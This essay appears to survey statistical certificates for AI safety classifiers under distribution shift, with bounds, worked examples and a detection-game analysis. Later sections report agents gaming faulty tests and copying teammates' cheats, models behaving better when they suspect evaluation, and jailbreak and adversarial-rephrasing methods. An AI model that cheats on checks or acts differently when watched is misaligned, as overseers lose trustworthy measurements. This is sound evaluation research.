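Judging one reply per prompt ignores all the other replies the model might have given. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total probability of unacceptable replies to a given prompt. VALID's certificates don't bound this kind of total, though BEAVER does so for only one prompt at a time. BEAVER requires the model's next-token probabilities, so it suits models with public weights and developers who test their own models.

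BEAVER treats the possible replies as branches of a tree. At the start nothing is resolved, and the probability of an acceptable reply could be anything from 0 to 1. The program then repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the branch is an unfinished reply, one run of the model divides its probability among the possible next tokens. If the reply is finished, the judge labels it. At every stage,

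lower bound = total probability of finished replies judged acceptable

upper bound = 1 − total probability of finished replies judged unacceptable

In a small example from the paper, a model responds with a computer command when asked to list some files, and the judge rejects commands that delete files. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found acceptable replies with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and an unacceptable one with a probability of 0.09. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. These bounds are certain, so they need no confidence level. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that starting with the most probable branch takes the least computation to resolve every branch above a given probability, because a branch can't be more probable than the one it grew from.

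Wadhwa and colleagues use sampling to handle the remaining uncertainty about which prompts arrive. They call a prompt risky if BEAVER's upper bound is below 0.9, which means the model gives an unacceptable reply more than 10% of the time. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary test request with an adversarial system prompt, a set of standing instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They then counted the risky prompts and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of prompts that are risky. The table gives these intervals.

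| Model | Leaking email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45–57% | 29–40% | 14–23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43–54% | 33–45% | 90–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48–60% | 34–46% | 83–91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47–58% | 27–38% | 26–37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45–56% | 46–57% | 90–96% |

For all five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the privacy test are risky. The paper's introduction extends this figure to all three tasks, but the detailed results include lower bounds as low as 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

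Only the lower end of each interval applies to the true share of risky prompts, because Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky. BEAVER leaves a prompt undecided if it has not reached a verdict by the time it resolves every branch above a chosen probability or uses up its budget. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, it found 103 prompts risky and 54 safe, and left 143 undecided. If all 143 were risky, the upper limit would be 86%, not 40%.

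The prompt distribution is also narrow. The privacy test has 10,000 possible prompts, all equally likely, which combine 50 requests with variations on a single set of instructions. The 42% is a sound estimate for those prompts, but an attacker has no reason to choose among them evenly, and most users will never send anything like them. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone who adopts a model recompute the figure for the prompts they expect to receive, but that requires estimating P.

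### How the adversarial distribution affected the result

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos and BEAVER on ten requests for an email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. For each request, Lumos drew 50 adversarial prefixes, and BEAVER bounded the probability that the model would keep the address private. An empirical Bernstein bound, which applies to averages of numbers between 0 and 1, then turned the 50 results into an interval for that probability. Averaged over the ten requests, the interval for Qwen-3 4B was 0.52 to 0.76. The upper end gives the paper's headline result, that this model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

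No single request had a result near 24%. The upper limit on privacy was 0.2087 for three requests and 1.0000 for the other seven, so the certified chance of a leak was at least 79% for three requests and zero for the rest. With 50 prompts, the Bernstein bound adds a margin of

7 × ln(80) / (3 × 49) = 0.2087

even if all 50 results are identical. The three upper limits are exactly this margin. By BEAVER's measure, then, the model leaked an address almost every time on all 50 prompts for each of those requests. The 24% is three tenths of 79%. Because the ten requests are the first ten in the dataset and not a random sample, the figure doesn't extend to other requests.

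The adversarial prefixes did not affect the 24% either. When Chaudhary and colleagues repeated the test without them, the same three requests had the same upper limit of 0.2087, so the average was again 0.76.

For Llama-3.2 3B, the lower limit on privacy was higher with the prefixes than without them for six of the ten requests, so the prefixes seem at first to have made the model safer.

| Request | Llama's certified privacy with adversarial prefixes | Without them |
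|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60–1.00 | 0.21–1.00 |
| Second | 0.68–1.00 | 0.08–1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.04–0.95 | 0.14–1.00 |
| Fifth | 0.00–0.56 | 0.23–1.00 |
| Average of all ten | 0.39–0.90 | 0.18–1.00 |

The intervals overlap for every request, so the results don't establish that either set of prompts is safer. The difference probably reflects how much of the tree BEAVER could resolve. In one example from the paper's appendix, Llama refuses the plain request but reveals the address with the prefix. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a low probability, and Wadhwa and colleagues found in another test that BEAVER often can't reach a verdict for this reason. The prefixes call for a bare answer, which leaves fewer likely replies to check.

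A tester who reported only the lower limits would nonetheless have certified Llama as private at least 39% of the time on adversarial prompts and 18% on ordinary ones. The certified figure can therefore rise when the prompts become more hostile, so a distribution called adversarial isn't necessarily a worst case. To claim that Q is harsher than real use, the tester has to compare the two and get intervals narrow enough to show a difference.

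These results also differ from those of a simpler test. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one reply per prompt and counted leaks, both models kept the address private 94–99% of the time. They attribute the difference to the models' default sampling settings, since BEAVER covers every reply the model could generate. That may explain the result for Llama, but it seems unlikely to explain the one for Qwen. If leaks had nearly all the probability for three requests out of ten, ordinary sampling should have produced them about 30% of the time. Perhaps the two tests counted different replies as leaks.

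### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A widely used model may answer billions of prompts, far more than anyone can test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to show up in a sample. They estimated how often a model's top choice would be one particular token on prompts from artificial distributions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to broader kinds of behaviour, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

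A prompt that the model refuses may still succeed occasionally, and its elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour. Even a test in which every prompt fails contains information about the highest elicitation probabilities among those prompts, and the forecast extrapolates from these.

1. Draw m prompts from Q, for example 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
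2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate S, the share of prompts that score at least as high. For the top prompt of 1,000, S is 0.001.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. The slope a is negative.
5. For a deployment with n prompts, find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this with the sign of b reversed.)
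6. Convert the score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three shapes. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line when ln S is plotted against the score. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type, but don't prove it. They base the argument on an analogy with how language models improve with more training, and check that the line fits.

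A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose that 1% of the test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Exponent (base 10) | Forecast for the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|
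| 100 (observed) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (observed) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it relies on. If the second observed exponent were −4.5 instead of −4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For models from 2024, they used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits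 a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

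These forecasts are useful for planning, but they are not certificates. They have no confidence intervals, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state that they study only growth in the number of prompts, not shifts between the two distributions. They hope that past usage will often resemble future usage, and suggest drawing test prompts from earlier traffic or a small trial release. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

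Extrapolating to rare events makes the choice of Q matter more, because a forecast for 100,000 prompts depends on the most effective one. If one real prompt in 100,000 comes from a skilled attacker whose methods are absent from the test, that prompt may well be the most effective, and the other 99,999 provide no evidence of it. The forecast can then be wrong by orders of magnitude even if Q describes the other 99.999% of the traffic perfectly.

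### Randomness that the defender controls

SmoothLLM, a defence proposed by Robey and colleagues in 2023, avoids one source of misspecification by having the defender randomise the prompts. The defender therefore knows the distribution of the changes exactly and does not need to fit it. SmoothLLM makes N copies of each incoming prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The language model answers every copy, and a majority vote decides whether the system treats the prompt as an attack. Many attacks append a carefully optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and this string tends to stop working when some of the characters change.

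What the defender doesn't know is how often an attack survives the changes. The original certificate assumed that an attack never works once at least k characters of its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two older models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that success falls off gradually. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random changes was approximately

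0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replace "never works" with "works with probability at most ε". Each copy then defeats the attack with probability

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k characters of the string change)

and the defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies do:

Pr(success) = the sum of C(N,j) α^j (1 − α)^(N−j) for every j from N/2 to N

In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24. For ε = 0.05, the fitted curve gives k = 6. At least six of the 24 changes land in the attack string about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives a success rate above 99.99%, compared with the 95% they set out to guarantee.

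This calculation depends on the threat distribution through ε. The theorem requires ε to hold for the particular attack string that arrives, but the value used here comes from a curve averaged over the attacks that Kumarappan and Mehrotra tried. Suppose one attack string in twenty survives any number of changes and the others never survive six changes. The average survival rate at six changes is then 5%, and with ε = 0.05 the formula gives 99.99%. The defence actually stops only 95% of the attacks, however many copies it makes, and it stops none if attackers switch to the strings that survive.

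Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted curve may not apply to other attacks or models. They note that attacks that rephrase a request persuasively, without relying on an odd string, are harder to disrupt and need a larger k. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes.

### Bounds for one fixed prompt

A tester can avoid choosing a prompt distribution by fixing a single prompt. The only randomness left is in the model's choice of tokens, which the tester can reproduce exactly. Nazeri and colleagues (July 2026) study this case and seek to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to the prompt.

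One way to compute a certificate is to sample replies and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of harm, but this gives little information about rare harm. In one example, testers sampled the same model on the same prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7, so the lower limit was zero, but they saw four at 1.0. Even with a fixed prompt, a bound holds only for the settings the tester used.

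To get a better lower bound, they search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones and add up the probabilities of those they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it leaves out only the harmful replies that the search missed. They guide the search with patterns in the model's internal activations that tend to accompany harmful text. If those patterns are misleading, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower but still correct.

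A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but it can't prove that a prompt is safe. BEAVER computes both a lower and an upper bound, at least for the replies of 16 to 32 tokens in its tests. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using roughly the same amount of computation for each. For toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, their version of the method proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. For insecure code from the same model, the counts were 13 and 18.

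Both methods still need a judge of harm. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, but they require that once any opening part of a reply is judged harmful, the reply counts as harmful however it continues. This rule works for a leaked password, because later text can't undo the leak. It is less suitable for offensive language, since a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it would count as harmful from the quotation onwards. The bound is exact for the judge's labels, including any mistaken ones.

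## How error in the threat distribution passes into the guarantee

Suppose a certificate proves that a classifier has a miss rate of at most ε on harmful inputs drawn from a fitted distribution Q. Let E be the set of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through. The certificate guarantees that Q(E) ≤ ε, but an operator needs to know P(E), where P is the distribution of harmful inputs in real use. If P can be anything, P(E) can be as high as 1, so a useful limit on P(E) requires a limit on how far P is from Q. There are several ways to measure that distance. The examples below all use ε = 10^−6, or one miss per million harmful inputs.

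### Adding the total variation distance

The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The classifier misses the input" is one such event, so

P(E) ≤ Q(E) + d ≤ ε + d

With d = 0.05, the limit is 5.0001%. One miss in a million has become one in twenty.

This bound can't be tightened if only the distance from Q is known. Moving 0.05 of Q's probability from inputs that the classifier catches to inputs that it misses gives a possible true distribution that is exactly 0.05 from Q and has a miss rate of ε + 0.05.

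### Multiplying by the largest ratio

Suppose instead that no input is more than B times as probable under P as under Q. Adding up the probabilities of the missed inputs gives

P(E) ≤ B · Q(E) ≤ B · ε

With B = 100, the limit is 10^−4. This bound keeps most of the benefit of a small ε, but B has to hold for every input in E, and the developer knows least about those inputs. Even a slight error can make B infinite. For example, if P and Q are bell curves of equal width with slightly different centres, the ratio between them grows without limit in one tail.

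### Using the average squared ratio

The χ² divergence uses an average instead of the largest ratio. Let w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) be the ratio at x. Under Q, w has mean 1 and variance χ², so the mean of w² is 1 + χ².

P(E) is the average under Q of w times an indicator, a number that is 1 for missed inputs and 0 for all others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of the indicator is just Q(E), so

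P(E) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · ε)

With χ² = 99, this is √(100 × 10^−6), or 1%. Most of the increase comes from the square root, since the formula gives 0.1% even when P and Q are identical and χ² = 0.

### Using the average log ratio

The KL divergence is the average under P of ln(P(x)/Q(x)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Sorting inputs into groups can't increase it. If the only groups are "missed" and "caught", and p stands for P(E), then for any p above ε

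p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL

The second term is never less than −p, which leaves a simpler condition:

p (ln(p/ε) − 1) ≤ KL

The left side is 0.0497 at p = 0.64% and 0.0506 at p = 0.65%, so if the KL divergence is 0.05 nats, the miss rate under P is at most about 0.6%.

The KL divergence can be small even when rare inputs become much more common. Suppose the missed inputs are 10,000 times as common in real use as Q predicts, so that they make up 1% of harmful inputs, and all others are slightly rarer. Then χ² is about 100, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that χ² depends on squared ratios, so a few very large ones dominate it, while the logarithm in the KL divergence reduces their effect. It also notes that e^KL never exceeds 1 + χ², but can be smaller by any amount. In this example, e^KL is 1.09 and 1 + χ² is 101.

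### When a finer certificate stops helping

The next table gives the limit on the miss rate under P for three values of ε. Each row is based on a different kind of knowledge about P, so only the change along each row is informative.

| What the operator knows about P and Q | ε = 10^−3 | ε = 10^−6 | ε = 10^−9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| No ratio above B = 100 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
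| χ² of 99 | 32% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| KL divergence of 0.05 nats | 2.3% | 0.64% | 0.36% |

With a total variation distance of 0.05, tightening the certificate from one miss in a thousand to one in a billion barely lowers the limit on the miss rate. With the KL divergence, a certificate a million times finer lowers the limit by a factor of about six. In both cases, a certificate much finer than the error of the fit adds little, so a developer who has one would do better to improve the fit. A finer certificate helps more if the operator knows χ², because the limit then shrinks with the square root of ε. It helps most if the operator has an upper bound on every ratio, because the limit then shrinks in proportion to ε. But a few rare inputs can make χ² and the largest ratio enormous, so both are hard to bound in practice.

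The partial shift in the earlier worked example shows how close the bounds come to the actual change in the miss rate. Weapon requests rose from 1% to 10% of the total, abusive messages fell from 90% to 81%, and the miss rate rose from 0.88% to 7.2%.

| Measure | Value for this shift | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.09 | 9.9% |
| Largest ratio | 10 | 8.8% |
| χ² | 0.82 | 12.7% |
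| KL divergence | 0.145 nats | 9.6% |

All four are fairly close because the shift favours the requests that the classifier handles worst. Other shifts are much less harmful. If the scores are normally distributed with a miss rate of one in a million, and their mean moves 0.32 standard deviations towards the threshold, the KL divergence is again 0.05 nats. The miss rate rises to only 4.6 in a million, far below the 0.6% that the bound allows. But to claim the lower figure, an operator has to know that the scores shifted in this way and that the normal distribution is accurate in its tail, which was uncertain for BERT's certificate.

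A published bound of this type needs very little information about the model. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use only the mean and variance of the losses on the tested distribution. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance ρ, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, their limit becomes

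ε + 2(1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²) ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

At ρ = 0.1, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5.7% for a classifier with a tested miss rate of 1%, 2.0% for one with a tested rate of 10^−6, and 1.99% even for one with no misses under Q. Weber and colleagues applied the method to networks as large as those used for ImageNet, but the user still has to supply ρ. A developer can also fix such a distance in advance and require the guarantee to hold for every distribution within it. Those distributions are then called an ambiguity set.

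If the tester knew P exactly, they would not need a worst-case limit. They could weight each result from Q by w, a method called importance sampling. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that this takes a sample of about e^KL in a fairly general setting. When every harmful request in the worked example becomes a weapon request, the KL divergence is ln 100, so e^KL is 100. This matches the rate in Q, where one prompt in a hundred is a weapon request. If Q never produces weapon requests, no sample is large enough.

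### Harms outside the support of the fit

When P includes a kind of harm that Q gives zero probability, the largest ratio, χ² and the KL divergence are all infinite, so their bounds are uninformative. The total variation bound still works because the distance never exceeds 1. A Gaussian mixture gives every point some probability, which avoids the infinities, but far from its centres the ratios are still too large to use.

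It is more informative to treat the missing harms separately. Let s be the share of harmful inputs that are novel, m the miss rate on those, and ε₀ the miss rate on the familiar ones. Then

P(E) = (1 − s) · ε₀ + s · m

Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of familiar attacks, 2% of attacks are novel, and it misses 60% of those. The overall miss rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.013

or 1.3%, thirteen times the certified figure. Novel attacks account for 92% of the misses. If the developer perfected the classifier on familiar attacks, the total would fall only to 1.2%.

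A miss rate of 60% on novel attacks is high but realistic. In Young's tests, the guardrail that scored 33.8% on new prompts classified 49 of 145 correctly. Of the 145 prompts, 135 were harmful, and the guardrail missed between 64% and 71% of those, depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts it classified correctly. Accuracy varied a great deal between models, and one model's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public ones. Young wrote the new prompts to probe particular weaknesses, so neither result is an estimate of m in real use. An operator who knows nothing about m can set it to 1, and the guarantee then depends on s.

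### Estimating the probability of what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating how common unseen attacks are. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good worked on it with Alan Turing before publishing it in 1953. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species.

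The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is the fraction of items in the sample whose kind appears exactly once. Suppose a red team collects 1,000 harmful prompts and sorts them by technique. Twelve techniques account for 960 prompts, and the other 40 prompts each use a technique that appears only once. The estimate is 40/1,000, so there is about a 4% chance that the next prompt will use a technique the team has not seen.

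To see why this works, set aside one of the 1,000 prompts at random. Its technique is absent from the other 999 exactly when it is one of the 40 that appear once, which happens 4% of the time. If the prompts are exchangeable, the one set aside is as good as a new one. In symbols, if technique i has probability p_i, both the expected share of such prompts in a sample of n and the expected unseen probability after n − 1 draws equal

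the sum over all techniques of p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The calculation doesn't require knowing how many techniques exist. If s is 4% and the other numbers stay the same, the overall miss rate becomes 2.5%.

The estimate is rough in small samples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a theorem that, for a sample of n prompts, the chance of the unseen probability exceeding its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−nt²). For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, t is 5.5 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself, and the count of 40 has its own sampling error. With 100,000 prompts, t falls to 0.55 points. Since the estimate moves in steps of 1/n, distinguishing an unseen share of one in a million from zero requires a sample of about a million prompts.

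The theorem also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and red-teaming rarely produces such a sample. If the organisers pay for originality, too many techniques will appear only once and the estimate will be too high. If participants share what works, the estimate will be too low. Suppose each of the 40 people with a unique technique shows it to a colleague, who submits one more prompt using it. Then no technique appears exactly once, and the estimate drops from 4% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about other techniques.

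The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the prompts. It is close to 100% if every distinct wording counts as its own technique, since nearly every prompt is then unique, and zero if the only categories are "weapons", "fraud" and "abuse". The useful categories are those within which the classifier performs about equally well, and the team may not know what they are until it has seen the classifier's failures.

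Like other methods that rely on exchangeability, Good–Turing estimation also fails once attackers deliberately change their methods.

### Whether the error can be measured

A small sample can be enough to show that a fit is wrong. The total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions over all events, so the difference on any one event is a lower bound on it. In the tests by Kezins and colleagues, BERT's fitted density put 55% of harmful prompts above the optimal threshold, while 86 of 100 records scored above it. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 86 out of 100 starts at 78%. If the records were a random sample, the fitted distribution is at least about 0.22 from the true one. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, with 80% and 100 out of 100, gives at least 0.16. With errors that large, the total variation bound would allow a miss rate above 15% for either model,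 whatever its certified share.

Showing that a fit is close to right is much more expensive. Computer scientists call the task identity testing. As *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines it, a tester has a complete description of Q over N cells and a sample from P, and must distinguish between P = Q and a total variation distance of at least d. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient, apart from a constant factor:

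√N / d²

A million cells could be 100 subjects in 100 languages and 100 styles of writing. For d = 0.05, the formula gives 1,000/0.0025, or 400,000 samples. That is fewer than one per cell, but they have to be harmful prompts from real use. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the tester needs about four billion exchanges and a way to find the harmful ones, including those that the classifier missed.

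The test also requires an exact match, which no fitted distribution achieves. Canonne and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume precise knowledge of a distribution, since models are misspecified, measurements are imprecise and datasets are contaminated. Accepting a good but imperfect fit requires far more data, because the number of samples then grows as N/log N, almost in proportion to N. For a test over a million cells that accepts distances up to 0.025 and rejects those above 0.05, their formula gives about 7 million samples, again ignoring constants.

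Even a successful test leaves an uncertainty of d, so it supports a miss rate of about 5%. The tester would need on the order of 10^15 samples to reduce d to 10^−6 and match the certificate. The test also doesn't measure differences within a cell. For example, P and Q can give the same probability to fraud requests in formal Spanish while P concentrates on the one wording that gets through.

With 400,000 harmful prompts from P, the tester would no longer need Q, because they could run the classifier on those prompts and count the misses. If there were none, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 7.5 in a million with 95% confidence, thousands of times lower than the 5% from checking the fit. A fitted distribution is therefore useful mainly when there are too few real examples to check it.

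### Behaviour that depends on the setting

All four bounds assume that E stays the same when the distribution changes. The assumption is reasonable for a classifier with fixed weights that scores one prompt at a time. It is less reasonable for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, because whether the agent misbehaves on a task may depend on circumstances absent from the test.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automated check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw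 a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. If an "input" means a programming problem, P and Q can be identical, with a distance of zero, while the failure rate goes from 7% to 94%. The broken assumption is that each input has a fixed chance of failure. If an "input" also includes the shared record, the failure rates are fixed again, but a test of lone agents gives no probability to records that contain a cheat. Those cases are outside the support of Q, and the mixture formula applies. If 10% of agents see an accepted cheat, the overall rate is

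0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.13

or 13%. But this 10% isn't a stable property of the environment, because each accepted cheat exposes more agents.

That feedback also breaks the independence assumption behind Clopper-Pearson intervals. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. A tester who treated 256 such agents as 256 independent trials would get an interval that is much too narrow.

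Blocking a bad output doesn't fully solve the problem if other agents can still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the large networks every agent followed the rule on a second problem. A developer therefore can't assume the 94% figure applies to another system, but can test agents in teams as well as alone.

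A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This result casts doubt on the assumption that a system treats test inputs as it would treat real ones. It may also give a lower bound on the distance between the test and real distributions. "The model suspects an evaluation" is an event, so if it happens in 96% of test runs and, say, 10% of comparable real ones, the two distributions are at least 0.86 apart. Calculating this bound requires the rate in real use as well, because if the model suspects an evaluation equally often there, the bound is zero.

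A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself make the test result wrong. The result's accuracy depends on how consistently the model behaves whether or not it believes it is in a test, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this belief's effect on the model's behaviour.

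A small experiment on a related model suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, when given a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut, took it in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, lowering its rate from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment tested only one explicit hint in one artificial task. If a recognisable test had the same effect as that line, a tester would measure a 7% failure rate for a system that fails 34% of the time in use.

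## What an adversary gains from the fitted distribution

People who send harmful requests can learn about the classifier and adjust what they send. This makes P partly their choice, and they have a reason to make the error in Q as damaging as possible. The analysis so far has taken the size of that error as given, whatever its cause.

In the earlier worked example, the fitted guarantee was 99.1%, the weighted average of the catch rates, but an adversary who sends only weapon requests faces the lowest rate, 30%. The operator can therefore promise only 30% against someone who can choose what to send. This also changes which improvements matter. Catching every abusive message would add 0.09 percentage points to the fitted guarantee and nothing to the worst case. Raising the catch rate for weapon requests to 60% would add 0.3 points to the fitted guarantee and 30 points to the worst case.

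Few adversaries can choose any kind of request, because their purpose determines what they need to ask for. Someone who wants to defraud pensioners has no use for weapon instructions, but can still choose how to word a fraud request. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of passing, a person who keeps trying has an even chance of success within 69 attempts, and can then reuse the wording that worked.

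### The detection game

In 2006, El-Yaniv and Nisenson, in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, analysed an adversary with complete freedom. They describe detection as a game in which the designer knows the distribution of safe inputs exactly. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in safe traffic. The designer chooses r(x), the probability that the detector flags x, and must keep the false alarm rate at or below δ:

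sum over all x of p(x) r(x) ≤ δ

The adversary sees r and then chooses h(x), the probabilities of the harmful inputs. The catch rate is the sum over all x of h(x) r(x).

The false alarm rate is the average of r over safe traffic, so at least one input that occurs in safe traffic has r(x) ≤ δ. An unrestricted adversary sends that input every time, so the catch rate is at most δ.

The designer can achieve a detection rate of exactly δ, the false alarm rate, by ignoring the input and flagging at random with probability δ. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best possible detector therefore misses 95% of harmful inputs, so perfect knowledge of safe traffic doesn't help. A deterministic detector does even worse. Because its false alarm rate is below 100%, there is some input it never flags, and the adversary can send that input every time without being caught.

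The proof doesn't depend on how the designer built the detector, so it covers a classifier trained on millions of harmful examples as well as a density fitted to safe ones. But the input in the proof is one that safe users send. If that input is harmless, like a request for a pancake recipe, the adversary gains nothing from it.

### Limits on the adversary that make detection possible

Suppose only the inputs in some set H would serve the adversary's purpose, and that these inputs make up a share p(H) of safe traffic. The designer can then spend all the permitted false alarms on H. If the detector flags everything in H with the same probability, that probability can be as high as

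δ / p(H)

or 1 if the ratio is larger. No other rule guarantees more, because the average of r over the safe traffic in H can't exceed this ratio. The table uses a false alarm rate of 0.05%, about the share of production traffic that Anthropic's final classifier flagged.

| Share of safe traffic that would also serve an adversary | Best guaranteed catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% or less | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
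| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 1% |

A useful guarantee therefore requires that harmful inputs rarely look like safe ones. Harmful inputs can otherwise be common, and the designer doesn't need to estimate how often each one arrives. The condition is plausible for requests for a complete weapon design, since few innocent people make them. It is much less plausible for a question about how a toxin affects the body, which a nursing student and a poisoner might ask in the same words. The overlap also depends on how the detector represents inputs. If its encoder maps a harmful prompt and a safe one to the same point, the detector can't distinguish them, even if a person could.

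El-Yaniv and Nisenson limit the adversary in a different way, by requiring the harmful distribution h to be at least a distance Λ from the safe distribution p. The distance is the KL divergence D(h‖p), which is averaged under h and measured in bits. The reverse divergence, D(p‖h), would be useless as a limit because an adversary could make it as large as required by almost never sending one particular safe input, without otherwise changing its behavior.

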